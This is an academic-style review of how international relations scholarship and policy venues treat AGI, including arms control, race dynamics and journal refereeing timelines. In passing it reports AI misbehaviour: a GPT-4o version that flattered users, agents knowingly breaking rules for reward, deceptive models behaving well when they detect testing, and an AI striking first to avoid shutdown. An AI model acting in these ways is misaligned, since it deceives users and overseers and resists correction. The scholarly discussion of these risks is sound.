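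### Weisiger on the limits of intelligence in war

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) considers what AGI would do for an army in conflicts involving countries without nuclear weapons, which are the majority, and in disputes over which nuclear powers would not risk a nuclear war. He says he is not equipped to judge how likely AGI is, and asks only what would follow if somebody built it.

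Weisiger argues mainly that a clever enemy avoids being predictable. Generals mix their strategies, as good poker players do, so even a perfect intelligence would lose some of the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If they had understood the plan sooner, they might have cut off and surrounded the German army. An AGI could have picked the plan with the best odds, but that plan could still have failed.

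Speed has limits too. In Ukraine, each improvement in drones has led the other side to find a defense, whether sophisticated jamming equipment or simple netting. The fighting destroys equipment so quickly that an army using AGI would need constant resupply, and factory output would limit what it could achieve. Even winning battles might not be enough. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the kind of government it wanted.

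Weisiger concludes from this that the first country to have a military AGI would gain a real but limited advantage. Governments that agreed would have little reason to develop it in secret or attack a rival that was ahead. Fearon adds that AGI would probably help defenders more than attackers in a conventional war, because attackers have to leave cover and cross open ground.

Weisiger's examples come from wars in which both sides learned at roughly the same pace. The argument is weaker if one side could design a new weapon every week and its opponent needed a year to respond, as believers in an intelligence explosion expect. The limit on production would then matter most, and it would hold only until the leader had automated its factories. Weisiger also relies heavily on disconnecting critical computers from networks. That makes an attack harder, but the Stuxnet worm reached Iranian equipment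 that had no internet connection.

### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Sarah Kreps, whose paper opens the September collection she wrote with colleagues, thinks that reaching AGI faster could make relations between states more stable. She starts from the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. What one state does to protect itself can frighten others, because they cannot tell whether it plans to defend or attack. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years. Until then, governments will have to guess how far their rivals have got, and she considers this period more dangerous than AGI itself. She compares it to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's intentions and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

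She also thinks AGI could help governments understand one another. It might simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or show leaders the side effects of economic sanctions before they imposed them. Governments and companies would run their own simulators but agree on common tests and formats, so that adversaries would at least work from similar forecasts.

The plan relies on openness, because faster progress reduces uncertainty only if others can see it. Kreps assumes that companies will publish test results and that outsiders will be able to estimate how much computing power they use. She admits that a country revealing its progress could lose out to one that hid it. This is a serious problem, since countries in a race have the most to gain from hiding what they know, and Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase secrecy. Even shared forecasts would not settle conflicts of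 interest, since two governments could agree on how a crisis over Taiwan would unfold and both still refuse to back down.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, sees speed as the danger. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He argues that companies that expect this have a strong reason to neglect safety in order to be first. As evidence he cites the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did. Outside testing of new models had also shrunk to a few days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months.

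Brundage acknowledges that better testing methods could explain part of that change. But if they explained all of it, he argues, companies would be fixing more faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too readily. He fears that similar haste in military systems could cause a "flash war," in which automated forces escalate faster than anyone can understand what is happening, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010.

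The disagreement is partly about when AGI will arrive. Moving faster could shorten a long and dangerous wait if AGI is decades away, but if Brundage is right about 2027, the wait is already short and more speed would mostly mean less testing. Kreps's plan would also need the kind of verification that Brundage wants, because a government would have to know that its rival's published results were genuine.

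### Arms control without a treaty on AI

Vaynman and Volpe explain why AI arms control would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can check a nuclear plant without learning much about the rest of a country's armed forces or economy. Civilian and military AI, however, look nearly the same, and both are used throughout the economy and the armed forces. To establish what a model is for, inspectors might have to see its algorithms, training data and uses, which would expose secrets that no government or company wants to share. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control and conclude that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would not work.

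They propose instead to regulate the weapons that use AI. Governments would agree to make military systems recognizable, for instance with special hardware, a digital watermark or separate networks. Rockets provide a precedent. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put missiles in underground silos to protect them, while space launchers stayed above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart.

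A cartel of leading states and companies would set the rules, and others would have to follow them to receive military AI or security guarantees. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join out of self-interest, as firms in other industries have. Timber companies accept certification because certified wood sells for more, and American chemical companies went along with the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because being left out could have cost them $600 million a year.

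A watermark helps only if a government puts it on all its military systems, and a government that meant to cheat would leave it off. Vaynman and Volpe recognize this, and say in a footnote that their scheme depends on several conditions, including that the first country to reach AGI must not gain an overwhelming ability to eliminate its adversaries. Their cartel could therefore work only if Fearon and Weisiger are right. If Aschenbrenner is right that a short lead could be decisive, every member would have too much to gain from cheating.

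Brundage is more hopeful about inspection. Training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of chips, which only a few companies can make, so inspectors could count the chips and ask what each large group of them had been used for. He would back the rules with export controls, tariffs and, in extreme cases, the threat of force. He agrees with Vaynman and Volpe that outward signs are unlikely to show whether a data center is doing civilian or military work. But his rules would apply the same safety standards to the most capable models whoever used them, so inspectors would have less need to tell the two kinds of work apart.

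Dumbacher (2025) argues in *The Path of Most Resistance* that the historical record also suggests a binding treaty is unlikely. She classes AGI with information technologies such as the internet, which do physical damage only through other equipment. States have signed treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but for cyberattacks they have agreed on little more than voluntary norms. The pattern has exceptions. Dumbacher counts radio as an information technology, yet international rules on radio frequencies are binding. Autonomous weapons are covered only by a political declaration, although she classes them as physical. States' agreements may depend as much on their interests as on the kind of technology.

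Karl Mueller asks how a country could discourage attacks on its AI industry without any such agreement. It could protect its laboratories and data centers, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals so that they see less reason to attack. These methods can conflict, since a country that is hard to hurt can't reassure its rivals by being vulnerable. Retaliation also requires identifying the attacker, which may be impossible after subtle sabotage. Mueller recommends that the leading country avoid exaggerating what AGI will do for its armed forces. He doubts that Washington could do this, because AI companies influence public expectations more than the government does and want to attract investors.

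### Lindsay's case against the AGI forecast

Lindsay's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), in the November collection, treats those exaggerations as the real problem. AI companies attract money by promising AGI, and he suspects they support safety rules partly because the rules would burden smaller competitors. Defense contractors and the officials who buy weapons benefit from the fear that China might win. He compares this to the cyberwar debate, in which warnings of catastrophe drew attention away from ordinary espionage.

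Lindsay also thinks the forecast is wrong. He argues that computers have no stake in anything, so they cannot supply the judgment about goals and values that guides military decisions. On November 24, 2025, he put the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero." He was more worried about a financial crash if investors lost faith in AI.

RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) reports that about a month later, after updates to Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, some technology commentators decided that AGI had already arrived. They meant a system that could match people at most economically valuable tasks. Lindsay meant a single system that exceeds people in every area of thought. Definitions and dates vary nearly as much among the other authors who gave them:

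| Author | What counts as AGI | When |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage | Avoids relying on the term; predicts AI that does almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people | By the end of 2027 |
| Vaynman and Volpe | Highly autonomous AI that matches or surpasses people at most economically valuable work | Early to mid-2030s |
| Mueller | AI that does many complex tasks better than people and can improve itself | Not before the 2030s |
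| Sarah Kreps | A system that reasons, learns and plans by itself across many fields | In 15 to 30 years |
| Lindsay | One system that exceeds people in all areas of thought | Almost certainly not by 2041 |

By December 2026, AI systems could complete complex programming tasks with far less supervision than earlier tools, and they did a crucial part of the engineering at AI companies. This progress counts against Lindsay's reasons for his estimate, though it does not strictly refute the estimate itself, because it does not meet his definition. He described language models as machines that produce plausible text without regard for truth, but a working program is useful even if the system that wrote it has no such regard. The progress also fits Brundage's forecast better than Kreps's.

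Lindsay's point about motives is still useful for deciding which claims to check, but it cannot show that they are false, since a company that profits from a forecast may also be right. He concedes that he could not do justice to the deeper questions about intelligence and politics in so short an essay, though a referee would probably have asked him to address them.

### Why invited authors cannot stand for the field

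Some prominent scholars take AGI seriously enough to write about it, but they tend to expect less upheaval than technologists do. Fearon, Weisiger and Dumbacher all expect nuclear deterrence or the ordinary difficulties of war to persist. According to Henry and Shattuck, the conference participants generally agreed. The participants thought attacks on data centers to prevent AGI were unlikely, called the AGI race poorly defined, and advised fitting AGI into existing strategic ideas instead of inventing new theories.

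This agreement may reflect the organizers' choice of contributors as much as opinion in the discipline. The two collections came from overlapping groups. Horowitz co-edited the first and directs the center that produced the second. Henry co-edited the September papers and co-wrote the conference report, and Sarah Kreps contributed to both collections, though her November essay was about AI in combat. The group was also close to American policymaking, since Horowitz served in the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024 (Perry World House, 2025). The collections may therefore omit scholars who declined because they thought AGI too speculative to discuss, or who were not invited because their theories were unusual.

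Zweibelson (2026), who was not part of the group, expects AI to exceed human ability within a decade and the "immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought to follow. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press), he calls for a new philosophy of war, which is nearly the opposite of the conference's advice. Only a survey of the discipline could show how common either view is.

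The collections make it less likely that journal articles are scarce because international relations scholars have nothing to say about AGI. Vaynman and Volpe had already worked out their theory of dual-use technology for a refereed journal, and needed only about ten pages to apply it to AI. Neither collection shows whether a journal would have accepted these essays, or whether any contributor submitted one to a journal.

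Hal Brands, a historian of American strategy, edited *Geopolitics of AI*, which Johns Hopkins University Press published in 2026. It includes a chapter by Paul Scharre on strategy for what he calls the AGI moment and one by Jim Baker on machines and international order. Rendall and colleagues cite Scharre as a sceptic of very rapid change, and Baker on the possibility that AGI would help countries make binding commitments. University presses usually ask outside scholars to review a manuscript, so a book like this tends to get more scrutiny than a lightly edited collection. But the editor normally chooses the contributors, and the reviewers judge the book as a whole, so a chapter on AGI doesn't have to be accepted on its own as a journal article does.

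## What refereed journals have published on AGI

Refereed journals of international relations appear to have published very little on AGI since the release of ChatGPT. A partial search of ten such journals on December 6, 2026, found no article published since January 2023 with AGI as its main subject. The ten were *International Security*, *Security Studies*, the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, *International Organization*, *International Studies Quarterly*, the *European Journal of International Relations*, *International Affairs*, the *Texas National Security Review*, *Contemporary Security Policy* and the *Journal of Global Security Studies*. Philosophers and AI researchers have written about AGI in their own refereed journals for years, and a few military and strategic studies journals now publish articles on it too.

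### How far the search reached

International Organization is the only one of the ten journals that the search checked title by title. RePEc, an open index of research papers, lists 105 of its articles and essays from January 2023 to February 2026, not counting corrections, on the page *Contact information of Cambridge University Press*. No title mentions AGI or superintelligence. Two mention AI or automation: Stephen Weymouth's essay on rival technology blocs, and Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz's study of threats that involve automated nuclear systems. For comparison, six mention climate and four contain the word "nuclear".

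The absence of AGI is less surprising given how few of the journal's titles are about AI. If one in ten of its AI articles were about AGI, it would publish one about every 15 years, even if its editors had nothing against the subject. Titles are also a crude guide to contents. Vaynman and Volpe's 2023 article on dual-use technology is on the list, but readers couldn't tell from its title that they would later apply the idea to AGI.

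Both AI titles come from the last two issues on the list, about three years after ChatGPT's release. The journal had none in 2021 or 2022. AGI became a main subject in Foreign Affairs only in 2025. If journal articles on it also took about three years to follow, the first would appear in about 2028, but two articles are too few to establish a usual delay, and Horowitz was writing about automated weapons long before ChatGPT.

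International Organization does publish work about the future. Leeds, Mosley and colleagues (2025) assembled 15 short essays for *The Future of Global Governance and World Order*, on subjects such as peacekeeping, refugees, trade and the dollar. Judging by the titles, most of the essays start from something already under way, such as Donald Trump's return to office or an American turn away from alliances. Only Weymouth's title mentions AI. An essay on AGI would have had to start from a technology whose arrival is disputed.

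Web searches pairing terms for AGI with the names of International Security, Security Studies, the Journal of Strategic Studies, International Studies Quarterly and the Texas National Security Review returned no articles from these journals. The search index lags by months, so it could easily miss articles from the summer or fall of 2026. The searches could also miss articles that use another term. Burdette and Demelash's paper, for instance, is about AGI, but its title refers to "advanced artificial intelligence".

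The search for articles on AGI did not cover International Affairs, the Journal of Global Security Studies, the European Journal of International Relations, Contemporary Security Policy, or recent issues of Survival, a strategy journal in which scholars have written about military AI since at least 2017. Any of these journals may have published an article on AGI.

### Existing AI and general-purpose AI

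The special issue on AI and the decision to go to war that Erskine and Miller introduced in January 2026 mentions AGI mainly to set it aside. They consider how existing systems could influence such a decision, either by responding to an attack automatically or by advising the leaders who decide. In their view, a language model imitates judgment without having any. It predicts which symbol is likely to come next, so it is working as designed even when its output is false. They fear that leaders will hand over responsibility to a machine that only seems to reason, not that AI will acquire unexpected powers and escape control.

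This is a good reason for a president to distrust fluent advice, but a weaker reason to dismiss AGI, because most definitions of AGI are about what a system can do. A system could break into a power grid without understanding anything in the human sense. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that the strategic behavior developers train into AI systems can be dangerous whether or not the systems are conscious. They also cite reports from August 2026 as evidence that AI agents already knowingly break rules to get a reward. Those reports appeared seven months after the introduction to the special issue, which shows how quickly a collection limited to existing technology can become outdated.

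*War and peace in the age of AI*, Sticher's essay in the British Journal of Politics and International Relations, comes closer to AGI. She writes about the move from narrow applications to more capable general-purpose models, and thinks the dispute over whether AI is a revolution or hype distracts from a change already in progress. Although many scholars worry about AI-made disinformation, Sticher expects leaders to end up with better information about their adversaries' intentions and actions. She argues that this would change how states interact, because uncertainty shapes so much of their behavior toward each other.

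Sarah Kreps made much the same argument about AGI in the RAND collection. A refereed journal has therefore published this reasoning about general-purpose AI, though neither essay shows that governments would be better informed. Rendall and colleagues expect more uncertainty. Tests of AI's abilities are often wrong, and a country could enter a crisis without knowing that its enemy had already hacked its systems. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win. Which effect is larger may depend on whether AI helps governments find secrets more than it helps them hide their own.

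*Interrogating the imaginary turn* (Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts, 2026) introduces a special issue of Contemporary Security Policy on "imaginaries", the shared ideas about the future that influence which technologies people build and how they use them. It lists studies of the imaginaries attached to AI, drones, cloud computing, tanks and rockets, among others, but none specifically about AGI. The approach would suit AGI well, since a researcher could study what officials believe about it without deciding whether they are right. Karl Mueller had already argued that such beliefs can cause or prevent a war even if they are mistaken.

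Such a paper would still need evidence, such as speeches, budgets or interviews, that officials hold the beliefs in question and act on them. Biegon and colleagues complain that scholars have adopted the term "imaginary" faster than they have worked out its meaning, and have paid too little attention to methods.

In September 2026, the same journal published a more typical article on military AI, by Anja Dahlmann, about why international talks on autonomous weapons have stagnated, according to *Neueste Veröffentlichungen*, a list of recent publications from the German peace research institute IFSH. Researchers can study those talks through statements and draft texts, but no comparable negotiations on AGI have produced such a record.

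In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a refereed article in the European Journal of International Relations, Matthew Rendall asks how states come to adopt a technology that could destroy them and then cannot give it up. His case is the atomic bomb, and he argues that relying on nuclear weapons will end in catastrophe in the long run. Rendall is also lead author of the October 2026 preprint on the dangers of an AI race, where he and his coauthors extend part of this argument to AGI. They argue that governments that have never experienced a nuclear war behave as if deterrence will always work, and that an AGI that seemed well behaved at first could make them just as complacent.

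The comparison is useful, though the two kinds of complacency have different remedies. A government can learn about the risks of nuclear weapons from decades of accidents and false alarms, but a deceptive AI's long period of good behavior might be misleading, because current systems can often tell when someone is testing them.

The table groups the articles by the place they give to AGI. Some of the classifications rest on titles and abstracts.

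| Place of AGI | Articles since 2023 |
|---|---|
| Main subject | None found |
| In passing | Horowitz in the Texas National Security Review; Erskine and Miller |
| Narrow AI or automation only | Schwartz and Horowitz in International Organization; Dahlmann in Contemporary Security Policy |
| AI in a broader sense, without AGI by name | Sticher; Weymouth in International Organization |
| A different technology, later compared with AGI | *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*; Vaynman and Volpe in International Organization |

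Horowitz, Rendall, Vaynman and Volpe have all published work on weapons or dual-use technology in refereed journals, but they published their work on AGI elsewhere. Inexperience with journals cannot explain that choice.

### Two reviews from 2024

In *AI Technologies and International Relations*, Bode reviewed international relations research on AI for the RUSI Journal, the periodical of a London defense institute. She sorted it by theme and considered whether scholars were relying on the discipline's existing concepts or developing new ones. The research was older than she had expected. It began with autonomous weapons, grew steadily through the 2010s and surged in the 2020s, by which time it also covered systems that sort intelligence and recommend decisions.

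Bode found four main themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. In three newer lines of research, scholars rethink what technology is, question the idea of an AI arms race, and identify who takes part in governing AI. AGI is not one of these seven themes. It would fit most easily under the balance of power, where scholars ask what happens if one state leads in AI and whether other states will feel threatened. Bode notes that many of these scholars start from Robert Jervis's security dilemma, while specialists in military innovation doubt that AI is as revolutionary as others think.

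Bode's account of how strategic studies treats technology suggests why AGI is an awkward subject for the field. Some scholars treat technology as a neutral tool that states use, while others treat it as a force with its own course of development, to which states can only adapt. An AGI with its own goals would fit neither view, because it could bargain, deceive and plan as a state does. But an AGI that obeyed its owner would still be a tool, however powerful, and Fearon analyzed one with ordinary deterrence theory. Whether the field needs new concepts therefore depends mostly on whether people can keep control of AGI.

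Bode's article reviews the literature by theme, so it doesn't show what share of the field's work on AI mentions AGI. *AI IR* (Baele, Bukhari and colleagues, 2024) is a forum in International Studies Review, a set of short contributions by different scholars. They describe the literature as thriving but fragmented. In the abstract, they list autonomous lethal systems, synthetic images and text, and "intelligent systems" as technologies already changing international relations, and they recommend looking closely at particular effects rather than making grand claims of an AI revolution.

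That advice leads researchers toward things they can already observe. It works well for studying drones or fake videos, but it would postpone research on AGI until AGI exists, when it might be too late to prevent a war over it. Most AGI strategy documents appeared after these two reviews. The forum was published in May 2024, a month before Aschenbrenner's essays, so both reviews are better evidence of where the field stood at the start of the AGI debate than of what it has done since.

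### Earlier articles and the word "first"

Any new article on AGI in a refereed journal of strategy or international relations would follow "Strategy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", which Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne published in the Journal of Strategic Studies in 2016. Bode cites it among the studies of AI and the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues cite it on the possibility that machines will avoid some of the biases of human decision-makers. They also cite it for the more radical idea that people and a powerful AI could each have a reason to strike first, even if both would have preferred to cooperate. People might fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI might expect people to shut it down.

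This is Jervis's security dilemma with a machine in place of one of the states. The argument makes sense only for an AI that can plan and act on its own behalf, which goes well beyond narrow AI. A leading strategy journal had therefore printed something close to an AGI argument six years before ChatGPT. Rendall and colleagues cite page 815 of an article that runs from 793 to 819, so this was probably a closing speculation and not the main subject.

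Payne returned to AI in Survival in 2018 and in the 2024 forum. He argued that AI's reliance on recognizing patterns makes it poor at tasks that require empathy or an understanding of context. In the Cuban missile crisis, a machine that assumed both governments would act rationally might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. This objection applies to systems less capable than AGI, since most definitions of AGI require a system to understand context about as well as a person does. It is still relevant to the years before AGI, when governments may rely on machines with uneven abilities.

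Scholars were also writing about a race to AGI well before the current debate. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of such a race, "Racing to the Precipice", in the journal AI & Society in 2016. Rendall and colleagues cite it for the danger that competition will lead developers to loosen their safeguards, which is also the main harm in Abraham and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. In a 2019 chapter in a book on AI safety, Maurizio Tinnirello applied offensive realism to AI and world hegemony. This theory holds that great powers seek dominance because they can never be sure of one another's intentions.

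An author could still claim to have published the first article mainly about AGI in any of the ten journals since ChatGPT's release. But checking even that claim would require a full search of all ten, including the text of the articles.

### Military and interdisciplinary journals

Journals outside the ten have more readily published articles with AGI or superintelligence as a main subject. In February 2026, Expeditions with MCUP, the online journal of Marine Corps University Press, published Zweibelson's call for a new philosophy of war, which he names "techno-eschatology" after the theological term for the study of last things. Ford and Wiener's *Thinking about Strategy in an Artificial Superintelligence Arms Race* (2025), which discusses the competition between states, appeared in the first volume of Defense & Strategic Studies Online.

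These publications are evidence that people in professional military education and strategic studies want to read about AGI. They are weaker evidence about refereeing, because some military journals use outside reviewers while others leave the decision to their editors. New journals, including the specialist one that reprinted the paper on MAIM, also lack a long record by which to judge their standards.

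Philosophy journals and journals on AI and society have published much more. In 2026, AI & Society published Simon Goldstein's "Will AI and humanity go to war?", whose topic would suit an international relations journal. The same journal published an article in 2025 on the international governance of advancing AI by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and the political scientist Robert Trager. Some political research on advanced AI is therefore peer reviewed but does not appear in the journals that most international relations scholars follow.

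A philosopher refereeing a paper on AGI may notice a gap in an argument about whether an intelligent machine would seek power but miss a mistake about how submarines evade detection, and a specialist in nuclear strategy could do the reverse. The argument that AGI will lead to war depends on both subjects, so referees from only one field leave part of it unchecked.

### The sources of the October 2026 paper

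Rendall and colleagues say that the field has concentrated "overwhelmingly" on narrow AI, and their paper tries to fill the gap. They describe three dangers of a race to AGI. The United States could lose the race, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of AI altogether. The first two dangers are familiar from past arms races, but Rendall and colleagues consider the third new.

Like Brundage, they expect a race to make developers neglect safety, and they add that it would make rivals less willing to work together on safety research. Responsible governments may also disagree about what is safe, and then the least cautious one determines the outcome for everybody, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

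Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start. They recommend joint research on AI safety and say countries should share their solutions even without an agreement. As a precedent, they cite the United States giving the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

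The precedent supports sharing measures that only improve safety. A lock makes a warhead safer without making it more destructive, but a method that made AI follow instructions reliably would also make it more useful to an army. A government might therefore hesitate to give a rival its best alignment work. It could more easily share tests that reveal dangerous behavior, although these might also help the rival improve its systems.

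The paper's argument uses Fearon and Jervis as background, but most of the works it cites on AGI come from outside international relations. The table sorts those works by where they appeared. The middle column includes works on AGI, superintelligence, losing control of advanced AI and the race to build it. The last column includes only those with "AGI", "superintelligence", "singularity", "intelligence explosion" or a close variant in the title. Both columns omit news reports, official documents, technical studies of current models and works whose venue is unclear from the notes. The larger numbers are approximate because some works were hard to classify.

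| Type of venue | Works on AGI, broadly defined | AGI term in the title |
|---|---|---|
| International relations and security journals | 1 | 0 |
| Other politics and policy journals | 2 | 0 |
| Journals in philosophy, AI, economics and other fields | 24 | 8 |
| Conference proceedings | 2 | 0 |
| Books and book chapters | 10 | 3 |
| Research institutes | about 15 | 6 |
| Preprints, personal websites, blogs and forums | about 30 | 8 |
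| Magazines and published commentary | about 10 | 2 |

The only work in the top row is Ayoub and Payne's article. Rendall and colleagues also cite articles on AI by Horowitz and Payne in journals of international relations and strategy, but these are about narrower systems. Fearon's 1995 explanation of why states fight and Rendall's article on nuclear weapons are not mainly about AI. Rendall and colleagues draw mostly on RAND's collection and Hal Brands's book for international relations scholars' views on AGI itself.

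Of the 24 articles in the third row, nine appeared in philosophy journals and six in AI & Society. Referees in those fields have approved work on AGI, so the subject is probably not too speculative for peer review. Referees at international relations and security journals may still expect historical cases or data, whereas a philosopher can publish an analysis of what would follow if a superintelligence existed.

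The count gives only limited support to the claim about narrow AI, because Rendall and colleagues chose the sources and their choices reflect their own fields. Leonard Dung, one of the three authors, writes mainly for philosophy journals and is an author of five of the 24 articles. Another group of scholars might have found political research that this one missed. A better test would count how many of the ten journals' articles on AI over several years discuss AGI, but Rendall and colleagues do not provide that figure.

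Their paper has an abstract and 119 footnotes, like a journal article, but it does not list a journal that has accepted it, and a search for its title found no published journal version. The paper had been public for about two months at most, so the absence of a journal version is weak evidence of how referees would receive it.

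## How editors and referees select, and how long it takes

Most refereed journals take more than two months to accept a manuscript. International Security usually takes three to four months to decide, and another five or six to edit and publish what it accepts. An author can post the same text on a preprint server within days. Venues also require different kinds of text, and some of their requirements are awkward for a paper on AGI.

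### The written rules

The table compares Foreign Affairs, RAND, a preprint server and three refereed journals. The entry for Security Studies comes from its *Guidelines for Contributors*, and the entry for the Texas National Security Review comes from the journal's rules for its scholarly section.

| Venue | Who judges the text before publication | Length | Sources | Is the author anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
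| Foreign Affairs | The magazine's editors | No stated limit | Few footnotes, but authors should be able to supply citations | No |
| RAND research report | Peer reviewers | No stated limit | Authors document data, methods, assumptions and limits | Not stated |
| SocArXiv (preprints) | No referees | Up to the author | Up to the author | No |
| International Security | Editors, then two or three referees | 8,000 to 15,000 words, including footnotes | Full notes | Yes, to the referees |
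| Security Studies | Editors, then normally at least two referees | 10,000 to 12,000 words preferred, 15,000 at most | Full footnotes | Yes, to the referees |
| Texas National Security Review, scholarly section | Editors, then at least two referees | 8,000 to 16,000 words, plus footnotes | Full footnotes | Yes, to the referees |

The editors of Security Studies do not want articles that are primarily about policy, a rule that would exclude most of what RAND and Foreign Affairs have published on AGI. International Organization is less strict. Its *Guidelines for Contributors* allow articles that propose a solution to a current problem, but favor those that also apply theory or address general questions that scholars already debate.

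International Security seems the most open to this work. It lists policy and technology among its four categories of article, and its editors favor authors who challenge conventional wisdom on important topics. But they rarely consider highly technical articles, and they reject short papers that are mostly opinion. They might therefore find a paper too technical if it spends half its length defending a forecast of AI progress, and could see it as advocacy if it simply assumes the forecast.

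RAND counts timely and actionable advice as part of good research and may expect a team to adapt its plans as circumstances change. International Security, by contrast, prefers articles that events will not make outdated.

The journal's editors could also have sought a paper on AGI. They rarely seek articles on a particular topic, but sometimes do when recent issues have neglected it. In the Stimson Center's *Scholarly Research & Policy Relevance*, one of the editors lists identifying possible submissions as part of the job.

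### RAND's reports, Expert Insights and testimony

RAND promises "rigorous peer review" for every research report, including the one by Predd and colleagues on the Two Moonshots exercises. It describes its Expert Insights series, which includes Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy and the collection by Kreps and colleagues, only as "perspectives on timely policy issues". A given paper in that series may still have been reviewed, but readers have less reason to assume so.

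RAND has a separate series for testimony that its staff submit to legislators and official commissions. The labels are easy to confuse. For example, RAND's web page for Mitre's Senate testimony has "Expert Insights" under the title and names the testimony series only further down.

The testimony drew on a paper that Mitre and Predd had published a month earlier. That paper has the same type of RAND number as the Expert Insights papers, so the five problems they presented to the Senate came from a series for perspectives rather than a research report. A reviewer would have had little data to check in the list, but might have asked for a ranking.

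Most authors cannot publish with RAND. According to its *Press Room*, RAND publishes commentary only by its own researchers. Outside scholars such as Fearon wrote for the Kreps collection by invitation.

### Journals that use both methods

The Texas National Security Review selects articles in three ways. Referees of its scholarly articles do not know who wrote them. Its Strategist section publishes shorter pieces, typically 3,000 to 8,000 words, by people with experience in government or the armed forces. Referees for that section may know who the authors are, and authors have to explain why their experience deserves special weight. For roundtables, the editors usually invite the contributors, and the journal does not mention outside referees.

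Horowitz's 2026 article on AI and strategic stability appeared in a refereed journal as part of a roundtable. He was probably invited to contribute, so the article is weak evidence of what anonymous referees would accept. He discussed narrow AI, so the article also doesn't show that journals publish invited work on AGI.

Ethics & International Affairs also publishes two kinds of work, refereed articles and essays of 2,500 to 3,500 words on timely subjects. Only the editors review the essays, which need few citations and generally appear sooner. Orbis, the quarterly of the Foreign Policy Research Institute in Philadelphia, generally finishes its review in a month but can take several months if it sends a manuscript to outside readers. Its limit is 7,500 words, less than International Security's minimum.

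Two other journals are closer to Foreign Affairs in how they select articles. The Washington Quarterly accepts manuscripts of about 5,000 words at its editor's discretion and looks for predictions or recommendations for the near future, which much AGI strategy writing offers. In an older description, the publisher of Survival, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, emphasizes that the editors shape the journal to be timely and encourage controversial views. The description does not mention referees, which suggests that Survival belongs with the edited publications, though scholars often write for it.

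International Affairs' *Author Guidelines* require double-blind review of every manuscript in a special issue, and the journal can reject individual papers after accepting the proposal for the issue. Guest editors who gathered five papers on AGI for International Affairs would therefore have less control over which were published than the editors of the Kreps collection had.

### Who turns manuscripts down

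Editors at refereed journals reject many submissions without consulting referees. In 2025, the Central European Journal of International and Security Studies (CEJISS) accepted 6.4 percent of submissions, and its editors rejected 90.8 percent without review. The journal published 77 percent of the manuscripts it sent to referees. Authors' main difficulty there was getting an editor interested, much as it is at Foreign Affairs.

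Security Studies may work similarly, though it publishes no comparable breakdown. Its publisher, Taylor & Francis, reports in *About this journal* that a first decision takes 9 days on average, but 75 days when referees review the manuscript. The difference suggests that editors reject most manuscripts without sending them to referees. They say they reject a significant proportion this way because a paper does not fit the journal, needs more work or clearly falls short of their standard.

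The journal's guidelines give an acceptance rate of about 7.5 percent, or 20 to 25 articles published a year from around 300 manuscripts, while Taylor & Francis gives 11 percent. The difference may come from the years covered or how manuscripts were counted. Both rates are low enough that a good paper can be rejected even if the editors and referees have no prejudice against its subject.

The absence of AGI articles proves little about bias unless we know how many were submitted. If Security Studies had received nine manuscripts on AGI, each with the usual 7.5 percent chance of acceptance, the probability that all nine would be rejected would be about 50 percent (0.925^9). With 30 manuscripts, it would be about 10 percent. These figures treat the manuscripts' chances as independent, which they are not really, since one editor may read them all.

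### One manuscript, finished in March 2025

Suppose an author finishes and submits an article on March 15, 2025, about whether AGI would lead to preventive war. The author can use any of these routes and writes a version of the right length for each. The journal dates apply only if the article is among the few accepted.

| Route | Publication date | Basis for the date | Major AI models released in the meantime |
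|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint server | March 2025 | A few days for posting | None |
| Foreign Affairs | About June 2025 | Assumes three months, because the magazine gives no waiting time | OpenAI's o3 (April), Anthropic's Claude 4 (May) |
| RAND Expert Insights | About June 2025 | Assumes three months | The same |
| Security Studies, without revision | Early September 2025 | 75 days to a decision and 98 from acceptance to online publication | The same, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August) |
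| RAND research report | Late 2025 | Assumes about eight months for review and production | The same, and perhaps Google's Gemini 3 (November) |
| International Security | Winter 2025/26 issue | The journal's own example of a manuscript submitted in March | The same, including Gemini 3 |
| Security Studies, with one revision | Mid-February 2026 | Adds 90 days for the author to revise and another 75 for review | All of these and several newer models |

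The September date is optimistic, since journals often ask for a revision before they accept an article. The later dates roughly match publication times at other journals. CEJISS took an average of eight months to publish an article online in 2025. The *Activity Report* of the Turkish journal International Relations gives an average of 360 days for its 24 articles that year, which went through two rounds of refereeing and several editorial checks. At that pace the article would appear in March 2026.

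Rejection by referees takes longer than rejection by editors. The American Journal of Political Science took an average of four days to reject an article without review (AJPS 2025). But if referees rejected the article after four months at one journal and another four months at a second, the author would submit it to a third in November 2025. If that journal took eight months to publish it, the article would appear in July 2026, and a revision could delay it until the end of that year.

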